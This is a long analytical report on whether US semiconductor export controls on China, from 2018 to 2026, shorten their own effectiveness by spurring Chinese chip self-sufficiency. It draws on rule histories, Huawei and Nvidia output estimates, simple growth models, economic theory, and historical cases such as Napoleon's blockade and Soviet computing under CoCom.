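# Whether semiconductor export controls shorten their own window by spurring Chinese self-sufficiency

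## What the export controls restrict, and what their window is

Semiconductor export controls require companies to get a government licence before they export certain chips, chipmaking machines or related know-how. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such controls to China as a whole, covering the most powerful AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these controls. Japan and the Netherlands, where several leading equipment makers are based, later tightened their own rules in similar but not identical ways.

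Analysts disagree about whether the controls shorten their own window. According to the backfire argument, they push Chinese firms and the Chinese state to build substitutes sooner, so the controls stop mattering sooner. Opponents reply that China set out to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and that the loss of foreign technology still holds it back. Two papers from the same Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), differ on this question. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and says they prompted an all-out Chinese drive for self-sufficiency. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study of the equipment industry, accepts that the controls raised China's desire for its own suppliers, but adds that faster progress "depends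 upon more than just desire."

### How an AI accelerator comes together

An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, is an assembly built for AI calculation, which the industry calls a chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, divides it into two core components, logic and memory.

Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, are made in a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, other machines etch, coat, clean and inspect it, and the foundry repeats the cycle for each layer. Each wafer yields many logic dies. A die can cover only about 850 square millimetres, and the number of transistors that fit on it depends on the process node, the generation of chipmaking. Memory makers stack dies of ordinary working memory to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM),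 which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic dies running. In the last step, packaging, a firm mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM this way.

Chinese chip designers can get logic dies from foreign or domestic foundries, and the controls obstruct both routes. TSMC of Taiwan, the leading foundry, needs a licence to make advanced dies for Huawei, although Huawei reportedly obtained about two million of them through shell companies before TSMC found out. At home, Huawei depends on SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, which cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI puts SMIC's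 best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. It expects the ratio to stay near two to one through 2030.

HBM is the tighter limit for now. Huawei's 2025 Ascend chips used HBM from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the controls have covered such memory since December 2024. Epoch AI considers the HBM shortage the binding constraint on Huawei's production in 2026. The controls reach packaging mostly through companies outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for foundries and packaging firms to run on the chips they handle. Inside China, packaging is the step that gives Huawei the most room to raise performance. The company plans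 to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970 of 2028, and most of that gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

The controls also restrict sales to the Chinese companies that build machines for foundries. Until October 2022, according to the CSIS equipment study, American firms could generally sell these toolmakers critical parts and expert advice. They now need licences to do so. Controls on chips, tools and parts take effect at different speeds. A ban on finished chips affects the buyer's next order, a ban on tools hurts most when a foundry wants to expand or move to a finer node, and a ban on parts for toolmakers may take years to affect chip output.

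### The rules from 2018 to 2026

The first measures targeted individual companies. In April 2018 the Trump administration restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a US list of organisations that sellers need a licence to supply with controlled goods. That July, according to Reuters reporting cited in the CSIS study, Washington persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence for EUV equipment bound for SMIC. The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, with the tightest limits on items needed only for nodes of 10 nanometres and below.

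The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (7 October 2022) shifted the controls from individual companies to China as a whole. The rule required licences for advanced AI chips and computers containing them, and for goods destined for Chinese supercomputers or for any Chinese factory making chips beyond set limits (for logic chips, roughly the 14 to 16 nanometre generation and finer). Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse them unless the applicant can justify an exception. The rule also barred Americans from supporting factories making chips beyond those limits without a licence, wherever the equipment came from.

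The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then tightened the controls twice. In October 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip rules. At the same time, BIS listed two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, so that foundries anywhere needed a licence to make chips for them, according to the law firm summary *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The same rule also brought HBM under control, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

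Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) dates a partial relaxation of the controls to December 2025, when President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

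The limits in that rule are based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 or H200 performs roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The January rule allows chips with a TPP below 21,000 if their memory bandwidth is also under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 54,000 and it does not qualify. A seller's shipments to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Nvidia shipped chips under the rule for some months and then, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, announced on 17 November 2026 that it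 had stopped.

The latest change, by contrast, tightens the controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100s by the arithmetic above. An operator who later starts to sell such access using chips already in place can also need authorisation for the change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Further provisions listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) include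 licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and a 90-day deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, those meetings led to new trade bodies, better communication on AI risks and a trade truce until 10 January 2027, but chip controls stayed in dispute. The data-centre rule took effect on the day the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. By then, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip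 War*. The rule was still in force on 1 December, when Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarised it for exporters.

### What officials said the controls were for

The legal texts of 2022 describe security in fairly narrow terms. In its notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) warned that advanced chips and supercomputers could serve "weapons of mass destruction, military modernization, and human rights abuses." According to the agency's announcement, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the aim was to limit China's "ability to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications."

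Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had set a wider goal that September. Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* quotes him as saying of advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." This broke with the older "sliding scale" practice, under which China could buy better equipment as the frontier advanced. The January 2026 rule has a much more modest goal. Its conditions are meant to ensure that Chinese computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States," which a very small American lead would satisfy.

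### The window and three ways it could end

The window is the period during which export controls keep China's AI compute materially below what it would be if the controls had never been imposed or had come later. It is not measured by China's gap with the United States, which could last for decades for unrelated reasons, or by how long the rules stay on the books, since they could remain there long after they stop making a difference. China's compute includes imported chips, smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, as well as chips made in Chinese factories, so the rule of November 2026 is as relevant to the window as a ban on shipments.

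People who say that the window is closing may have any of three events in mind.

- **Self-supply.** Chinese firms come to provide most of the accelerators that China buys.
- **A fixed amount.** China reaches some set quantity of compute, for instance enough to train a model with a particular dangerous ability.
- **Parity.** China matches the frontier, in the quality of its chips and in the total compute they provide.

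Self-supply is the easiest measure to report but the least reliable guide to whether the controls are working. A ban on imports raises the localisation rate, the share of Chinese purchases that Chinese firms supply, by shrinking total purchases. Suppose Chinese buyers get 20 units of compute from domestic firms and 80 from Nvidia. A ban removes the 80, and domestic firms raise their output to 30. The localisation rate rises from 20% to 100%, while the country's new compute falls by 70%. Self-supply does leave Washington with less to withhold in future, but China can reach it while the controls are still severely limiting its compute.

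James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that homemade chips "corner the China market," but Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia 5.9 million accelerators. It converts these to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's rated computing power by that of one H100. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much. This comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, and it overstates Huawei's position because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, but no plausible correction would close a gap of about 25 to one.

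If the window closes when China reaches a fixed amount of compute, the date depends heavily on the amount chosen. On the same figures, Huawei's 2026 production would cover a single cluster of 100,000 H100e almost nine times over, but reaching 10 million at that rate would take more than eleven years. Controls can delay that date but cannot prevent it while Chinese output keeps growing, and better algorithms bring it closer by reducing the compute that a given ability requires. A fixed amount fits the military concerns in the 2022 notice, whereas Sullivan's goal was a lead, which would end only at parity. The window could still close before parity if China caught up with where it would have been without the controls and that was still some way behind the United States.

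The length of the window also matters to some people who work on AI safety, for reasons unrelated to rivalry with China. They want to limit the compute behind the largest models so that research on controlling such systems, and on defences against their misuse, has time to catch up. Chips are a practical thing to limit because inspectors can count them and few factories can make them. While controls hold one leading country back, developers in the other can test for longer or slow down with less fear that a rival will overtake them, though they might not do so. The backfire argument matters to this group because controls could delay China now but stop restraining it later, when AI systems are likely to be more capable. If controls gained two years now but gave China an independent chip industry five years early, for example, any agreed limit on compute would then depend on Chinese chipmakers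 as well as on TSMC and Nvidia.

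## How a restriction could speed up domestic substitution

When a government bars foreign suppliers from a market, domestic suppliers gain the foreign firms' customers but lose whatever they themselves bought abroad. Export controls therefore have two opposing effects on Chinese chipmakers. The incentive effect is the extra demand, money and effort that controls direct to them. The denial effect is how much the loss of foreign chips, tools, parts and know-how slows these chipmakers and the companies that use chips. The backfire argument holds only if the incentive effect is larger.

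### The argument as its supporters put it

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes the fullest case. It is by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, the analysts who called the controls a palliative. The Chinese government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades before the controls, and from 2014 it spent heavily on the industry, but buyers preferred foreign chips because they worked better. The three analysts argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the willing customers they lacked, because a company that may lose its foreign supplier has its own reason to help a domestic one improve. They think this change in buyers' incentives matters more than the added push to government policy. But by their own figures, Chinese firms supplied only about 30% of the chips China used in 2025, three years after the October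 2022 rule and against an official target of 70%, which fits their argument poorly.

American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that, without the controls, Chinese chip factories would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior Chinese machines. According to the essay, the controls mean that every new factory in China will probably be able to run with half its tools made domestically by 2028, even without government support. This is one well-informed observer's judgement, and it combines an untestable counterfactual with a forecast.

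Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the same case in mid-2026. When an interviewer asked how Huawei had come up with its new chip design, LogicFolding, Xu said the company would never have done such a thing if the United States had not forced it to. He thanked Washington for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow," according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*.

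Huawei has an interest in that story. Xu was giving interviews to promote a design method that he said could deliver leading performance from 7-nanometre technology at lower cost (Gong, 2026, *Huawei's 'Tau Scaling Law' promises high-end chip performance on mature nodes*). Nvidia and TSMC replied that the industry had used similar techniques for about a decade, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Huawei would gain if officials in Washington decided that controls were useless. It also gains while the controls last, because they keep Nvidia out of its home market, so Xu's thanks may be sincere. His thanks are good evidence that Huawei likes its new customers, but much weaker evidence that China has better chips than it would have had without the controls. Xu conceded that Huawei's chip production is some years behind, according to TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*.

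Americans who make the argument also have interests at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long warned that bans would force Chinese firms to build rivals to Nvidia's products, and he wants to sell those products in China. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) calls Huawei the main beneficiary of the controls. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

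Defenders of the controls accept much of this. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely was never realistic, and that the controls buy time. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told the same outlet that China would probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. Both sides therefore expect China to become self-sufficient, but they disagree about when, and about what happens to Chinese compute in the meantime.

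### From fear of a cut-off to better products

The process begins when a restriction makes companies fear losing access to foreign technology. Castro points out that companies cannot build billion-dollar businesses on technology that may disappear at the next change of rule or administration, so they invest in alternatives they control. But they can also stockpile foreign equipment. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment of the controls, described Chinese chipmakers buying heavily from Dutch and Japanese toolmakers before those countries' restrictions took full effect. Chipmakers worried about losing access may therefore spend more on foreign tools for a year or two before they spend any of that money on Chinese ones.

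Chinese buyers' fear of losing supply also outlasts the restriction that caused it. The denial effect ends once a seller ships again, but a buyer who has watched Washington ban a chip, approve it and attach new conditions has little reason to trust the next licence. A government that switches controls on and off could therefore end up with the worst combination for its own aims, losing much of the denial effect while keeping most of the incentive effect.

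A restriction can also guarantee customers for domestic toolmakers. In an open market, a chipmaking machine that fails more often than its foreign rival will not win orders, and without orders its maker cannot fix it. According to the CSIS localisation essay, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite state support since 2014. Their share reached 35% in 2025. The essay attributes the increase to the controls, but adds that the gains probably reflect sales for older nodes, where Chinese machines were already closest to good enough.

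A restriction can also reduce demand for Chinese tools. A production line needs all its machines, so a factory that cannot get one foreign tool may postpone its orders for the Chinese tools around it. *Balancing the Ledger* noted that SMIC warned in February 2023 that trouble securing key equipment could delay mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters. The memory maker YMTC, also short of equipment, was reportedly laying off a tenth of its staff. Chipmakers in that position stick with Chinese toolmakers but buy little from them.

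Chinese firms would also gain only part of the sales that American firms lose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), another ITIF study, modelled a full break in semiconductor trade between the United States and China. In the model, American firms lost about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Mainland Chinese firms picked up about $9 billion of that and South Korean firms $21 billion, with most of the rest going to Europe, Taiwan and Japan. The incentive effect on Chinese firms is weak where suppliers in allied countries keep selling. It is stronger for AI accelerators, because Nvidia's best-known non-Chinese rival, AMD, is also American and faces the same controls.

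A restriction also attracts state money, because a visible threat makes the spending easier to justify. The third phase of China's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but officials have paid it out slowly after earlier corruption scandals, according to American Affairs. A newer state venture fund, which may raise up to 1 trillion yuan for chips, AI and other technologies, plans to hold its investments for fifteen to twenty years. Money on that timetable would do little to close a window within five years. Funding also cannot buy equipment that no one is allowed to sell to China. Sanders considers access to advanced manufacturing equipment, rather than a shortage of logic chips as such, the basic constraint on Chinese production of AI chips. Some of the new money therefore goes to recreating, at higher cost, tools that Chinese factories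 could once buy.

Export controls could speed up domestic substitution by giving Chinese toolmakers more chances to learn from use. Engineers find a machine's faults by running it in production, and a factory with no alternative has to tolerate those faults while they do. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of ordinary working memory, has had no access to American tools since January 2025, and an essay in American Affairs describes it as an incubator for Chinese equipment companies. Because memory is somewhat easier to make than logic, the essay predicts that toolmakers will perfect their machines in memory production and then apply the experience to logic.

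The controls also cut Chinese firms off from some of the foreign experts they learn from. The October 2022 rule forced American engineers at Chinese chip firms to either resign or break the law, a choice that *High Technology Competition* calls career-ending. YMTC lost American servicing of the machines it already had. According to the CSIS localisation essay, even China's reported prototype of an EUV machine depended on former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes all such machines, and on parts from ASML's older models. Chinese engineers can learn a great deal by taking foreign technology apart, but they learn more slowly without the people who designed it.

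Scale also matters, because a chipmaker learns from each wafer it processes and spreads its development costs over the chips it sells. The controls have concentrated demand on very little capacity, and a guaranteed market is worth less to a designer who cannot get chips made. Several Chinese designers of AI chips, including Biren and Moore Threads, can no longer use TSMC. American Affairs reports that they now compete with Huawei for production lines at SMIC, which agreed to give them only limited capacity. SMIC also pushes its DUV machines beyond their intended use, often with low and inconsistent yields, which means that many of the dies on each wafer do not work.

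In the final step, sales pay for research that improves the next chip, and the improved chip wins customers who no longer need to be forced to buy it. Tom's Hardware describes this process but adds that the ban set Chinese AI back by a few years. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell likewise concede that equipment controls have so far kept China from producing chips beyond the 7-nanometre node. They also cite a 9.8% fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, though a rule announced in October can explain only the last part of that year. Even a much-improved Chinese accelerator can still be much worse than the Nvidia chip its buyer would have chosen.

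### How much sooner self-supply arrives

The steps together change the growth rate of Chinese output, and a short formula turns growth rates into dates. If domestic output must grow by a factor F, and grows at a continuous rate g, the time needed is

T = ln(F) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. To convert an annual growth rate, add one and take the logarithm: growth of 50% a year gives g = 0.405, and 80% gives g = 0.588.

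In a hypothetical example, Chinese firms make 1 unit of compute a year and Chinese buyers want 20, so domestic output must grow 20-fold to meet demand. At 50% annual growth, that takes 7.4 years. If controls raise growth to 80%, it takes 5.1 years, which is 2.3 years sooner.

In the formula, a lower growth rate does more damage than a one-time loss of output because it compounds. Suppose a ban on foreign foundries halves Chinese output at the start, so that F becomes 40. At 80% growth, this delays self-supply by only 1.2 years. If the denial effect were the stronger one and growth fell from 50% to 40%, self-supply would take 8.9 years, and the controls would have prolonged Chinese dependence by a year and a half. The backfire argument thus depends mainly on whether losing tools, parts and expertise slows Chinese firms every year or only until they find replacements.

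Even if the argument is right about growth, bringing self-supply forward by 2.3 years does not make the controls counterproductive. Without controls, Chinese buyers get their full 20 units every year, at first from Nvidia and increasingly from domestic firms. China remains dependent until year 7.4 but loses no compute, because nobody exploits that dependence. With controls, buyers go short throughout the 5.1 years before self-supply, by a total of about 70 units, or three and a half years of demand. Demand is constant in this example, so the window closes when China can supply itself, and the controls never leave Chinese buyers better supplied than they would have been without them.

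### A control held in reserve

Comparing export controls with no controls at all is too lenient a test. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) recounts the argument of David Baldwin, a political scientist who wrote a standard work on economic statecraft, that governments should judge an economic instrument against the alternatives and against a counterfactual. The serious alternative to imposing controls in 2022 was to save them for later. Two months after the October rule, CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) raised the question of whether the United States had squandered future leverage over China's AI and weapons development.

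In the same example, suppose Washington waits three years before imposing the control. Chinese output grows at 50% a year until then and reaches 3.4 units. The control then raises growth to 80%, and China reaches self-supply 6.0 years from the start instead of 5.1. The control ends later but lasts only 3.0 years.

All this assumes that Beijing does not expect the control. If the threat alone makes Chinese firms and officials act, growth rises before Washington restricts anything, and Washington gains less by waiting. The table shows four versions. It leaves out smuggling and stockpiles, which would lower every figure in the last column.

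| When the control starts | Chinese growth before it starts | Year of self-supply | Years the control lasts | Units of compute denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | – | 5.1 | 5.1 | 70 |
| After 3 years, no advance reaction | 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 32 |
| After 3 years, some reaction to the threat | 65% | 5.5 | 2.5 | 24 |
| After 3 years, full reaction to the threat | 80% | 5.1 | 2.1 | 18 |

A control that starts after three years, with no advance reaction, would deny 32 units from then on. One that started at once would deny only 18 in the same later period, because Chinese firms would already be bigger. But waiting would also mean not denying buyers 52 units in the first three years, so it is better only if a unit denied later matters at least 3.6 times as much as a unit denied now. Someone who expects the dangerous AI systems to arrive in years four to six could believe that. A growing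 market would also favour waiting, because more compute would be at stake later.

If Chinese firms react as strongly to the threat of a control as to the control itself, waiting has no advantage. Self-supply arrives in year 5.1 whether or not Washington acts at once, so delay gives up three years of denial. Holding a control in reserve as leverage works only if the threat is credible, and a credible threat gives Chinese firms a reason to prepare. By October 2022 the United States had already cut off ZTE and Huawei, so Chinese planners needed no further evidence of the threat and would have had reason to doubt an American promise to hold back.

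### Catching up with a moving frontier

Demand for AI compute is growing, and so is the output of Nvidia and TSMC. If the window closes only at parity, Chinese output has to grow faster than frontier output to close it. Suppose Chinese output grows by 80% a year and frontier output by 150%. Chinese output as a share of frontier output would then fall by 28% a year (1.8/2.5 = 0.72). After three years, Chinese output would be almost six times larger, but its share would have fallen by nearly two thirds.

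In this case, the incentive effect of the controls has slowed China's relative decline, since the share would have fallen by 40% a year at 50% growth, but China is still not catching up. China gains on the frontier only if its output grows faster than the frontier's. The time to parity is then the logarithm of the starting gap divided by the difference between the two continuous growth rates. With the frontier growing 2.5-fold a year, a gap of 25 to one, about the size of Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 2026, takes 17.7 years to close if China triples its output every year and 6.8 years if China quadruples it.

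Self-supply also depends on Chinese output catching up with Chinese demand. F rises with demand, so the date moves further away when demand grows faster than output. Only a fixed amount of compute gives a target that doesn't move, and faster output growth always brings the date of reaching it nearer.

Controls could also help China catch up by slowing progress at the frontier. Long argues that American chipmakers who lose Chinese sales will spend less on research. But her $77 billion figure comes from a model of complete decoupling, which is far broader than a ban on advanced chips and tools. A CSIS study of thirty firms, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no harm to innovation from the actual controls as of late 2024.

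### What economic models say about coercion and scarcity

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models why countries diversify away from a supplier that may coerce them. In the model, one powerful country, the hegemon, controls an input that other countries need. The main application is financial services, such as payment systems, but the model is meant to cover any input with strong economies of scale.

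In the model, each government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, and cannot change them afterwards. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer that lets it keep the input if it meets certain demands, including a payment. Finally, firms produce. A firm that earns V with the input and V₀ without it will accept any payment up to V − V₀. This difference measures the hegemon's power, and the hegemon sets the payment equal to it.

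In an invented example, a firm earns 100 with foreign technology and 40 with the domestic substitute. The hegemon can charge 60 for its technology, so the firm ends up with 40 whether it accepts or refuses. But the substitute improves as more domestic firms use it. If the government bans the foreign input and everyone switches, the firm might earn 50. The government therefore bans it, and the hegemon collects nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, each country blocks the hegemon's input completely and subsidises its own.

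They also prove that the hegemon can do better by committing to limit its own power. If it could commit to charging only 10, for example, the firm would keep 90, its government would no longer need a total ban, and both sides would gain. This result is the best theoretical support for the view that American restraint would have kept China dependent.

How far the model applies to chips depends on what Washington wants. In the model, the hegemon threatens a cut-off to extract payments or concessions, and it never has to carry out the threat because firms accept its offers. The October 2022 rule imposed the cut-off as an end in itself. A promise not to deny chips would preserve American leverage, but officials wanted that leverage in order to deny chips. The H200 policy of December 2025 is closer to the model because Washington offered access in return for a 25% fee. Beijing responded by discouraging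 purchases.

Other assumptions limit the result. In the basic model, decoupling is complete because the hegemon takes everything above V₀. Clayton and colleagues call complete decoupling an extreme outcome, and their general model produces only a tendency to move away from what the hegemon controls. They also assume a medium run in which a country cannot build a substitute after it has been cut off. That assumption fails for a window that may last five or ten years, since China has kept building substitutes throughout.

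In the model, the hegemon's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply, so it loses a great deal of power when its share falls from 95% to 85%. China could therefore blunt American threats with a modest domestic industry, long before that industry could fully supply the country's AI developers. The first 10% of domestic supply, however, reduces the amount of compute denied to China no more than any other 10% does.

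*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao 2024) estimates a model of competition among chip foundries and finds that the best level of subsidy depends on the risk of a trade disruption, and is low when that risk is low. A control, or a believable threat of one, raises the risk and so strengthens the case for state money. This assumes a government that weighs costs against benefits. A government already committed to self-sufficiency for political reasons might have spent the money anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon and co-authors in which very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let the rival evade them. The best policy in the model is somewhere in between, provided that the regulated firms can afford to comply. Whether the present controls are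 stricter or more lenient than that is an empirical question.

Scarcity can encourage or discourage innovation. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) finds that a shortage of workers leads to more technological progress when new technology makes an additional worker less valuable, and to less progress when it makes an additional worker more valuable. In some standard growth models, the first case cannot occur.

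His paper concerns labour, but the distinction also applies to chipmaking, with foreign tools in place of workers. A Chinese etching machine is a substitute for an American one, so barring the American machine makes the Chinese one worth developing. The Chinese machine is also a complement to ASML's lithography machines, because a factory that prints finer patterns with repeated DUV exposures needs more etching. Barring the ASML machines would shrink the market for Chinese etchers. A control is therefore more likely to backfire if it covers one replaceable tool than if it covers the tool all the others depend on.

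There is direct evidence that Chinese firms respond to a narrower control with more research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) examines a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of certain civilian goods with military uses, comparing the restricted goods with goods that narrowly missed the list. Firms affected by the rule sharply cut their imports of the restricted products, while their research and development spending rose by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. These estimates assume that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Research spending and patents are also early steps toward substitution, so the estimates do not establish how soon a firm could make a product as good as the one it had lost.

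## What earlier embargoes did to the target's own industry

Companies that lose a foreign supplier may spend more on research, but only older cases can show whether that research led to competitive products. French cotton spinning grew quickly under Napoleon's blockade of British goods, but Soviet computing lagged behind the West through four decades of export controls. American satellite export rules and Japan's restrictions on chemical exports to South Korea had more mixed effects.

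### French cotton behind Napoleon's blockade

Napoleon's Continental Blockade, declared in 1806, closed European ports to British goods to damage Britain's economy. It also shielded French cotton spinners from much stronger competitors. British inventors had mechanised spinning in the late 18th century, and in 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, against 900 in France. Britain banned the export of spinning machinery, and the emigration of skilled workers, until 1843. French spinners were therefore in a position somewhat like that of Chinese chipmakers today, with less foreign competition at home and no legal access to the best foreign machines, although in France's case the spinners' own government kept the foreign product out.

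Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, measured the effect using the blockade's uneven enforcement. British merchants could smuggle goods into southern France through Gibraltar, Malta and Spain, but the northern routes were long and unreliable. Juhász used shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the wars. The average route lengthened from the equivalent of 379 kilometres overland to 1,055, with the largest increases in the north-west. If protection helped French spinners, their capacity should have grown most where British yarn had become hardest to get.

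Cotton-spinning capacity in the French Empire rose from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812, while the Napoleonic Wars disrupted trade with Britain. The most striking growth was along the English Channel, and southern regions generally stagnated. Juhász found that capacity grew more in departments where the cost of trading with Britain had risen more. The estimated difference in growth between departments at the 25th and 75th percentiles of that rise was about as large, per person, as the average department's capacity in 1812. She found no such pattern in wool or leather, which France and Britain traded less, or in cotton before 1803, once she allowed for access to large towns.

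The gains also lasted after the blockade ended. For each extra spindle that a region owed to protection in 1812, it had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. France went from being a net importer of cotton goods before the wars to a net exporter by the end of the blockade. The published version of the study, Juhász (2018), reports that the protected regions had higher industrial output per person up to the second half of the 19th century, but not later.

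This is the best evidence that protection can create a lasting industry, but the comparison shows only how much more the north gained than the south. It does not show how much the whole French industry gained, because northern mills may have taken business from southern ones. French buyers also paid for the growth. In the northern department of Eure, machine-spun yarn cost two to three times what it had cost in London before the blockade.

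The technology was also simple by modern standards. A jenny originally cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and most French mills at the time probably ran on muscle power. French entrepreneurs could build the machines from British blueprints with help from a few hired British engineers, and they could still buy raw cotton, at a higher price, from Brazil, the Levant and the United States. But Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, describe trial and error in French mills after they adopted the machines, and note that new technologies take time to raise productivity.

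### Soviet computing under CoCom

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The restricted goods included computers, software, telecoms equipment and metalworking machinery. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but struggled with mass production. According to one CIA report, its planners based the RYAD series of computers on the IBM 360 so that the machines could run IBM's programs. Western controls had so far kept them from getting the equipment they sought to mass-produce integrated circuits.

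The Soviets later obtained much of the technology they wanted. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for the controls on China, reports that about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s. American and West German firms helped build the most advanced Soviet chip plant. CoCom members also granted thousands of exceptions a year during détente in the 1970s. Violations encouraged further violations. Japan's Toshiba Machine refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones.

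Estimates of how far behind the Soviets were vary. The US Defense Department calculated that stolen and smuggled technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That is hard to reconcile with a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the department's export controls, that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. Both estimates came from a department that wanted strict controls. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reported that Western experts generally put the Soviet lag in information technology at five to ten years or more.

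None of these sources describes the Soviet computer industry catching up. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* predicted that the Soviets would fall further behind during the 1980s. According to Tech Monitor, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences admitted that even a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only maintain the existing lag.

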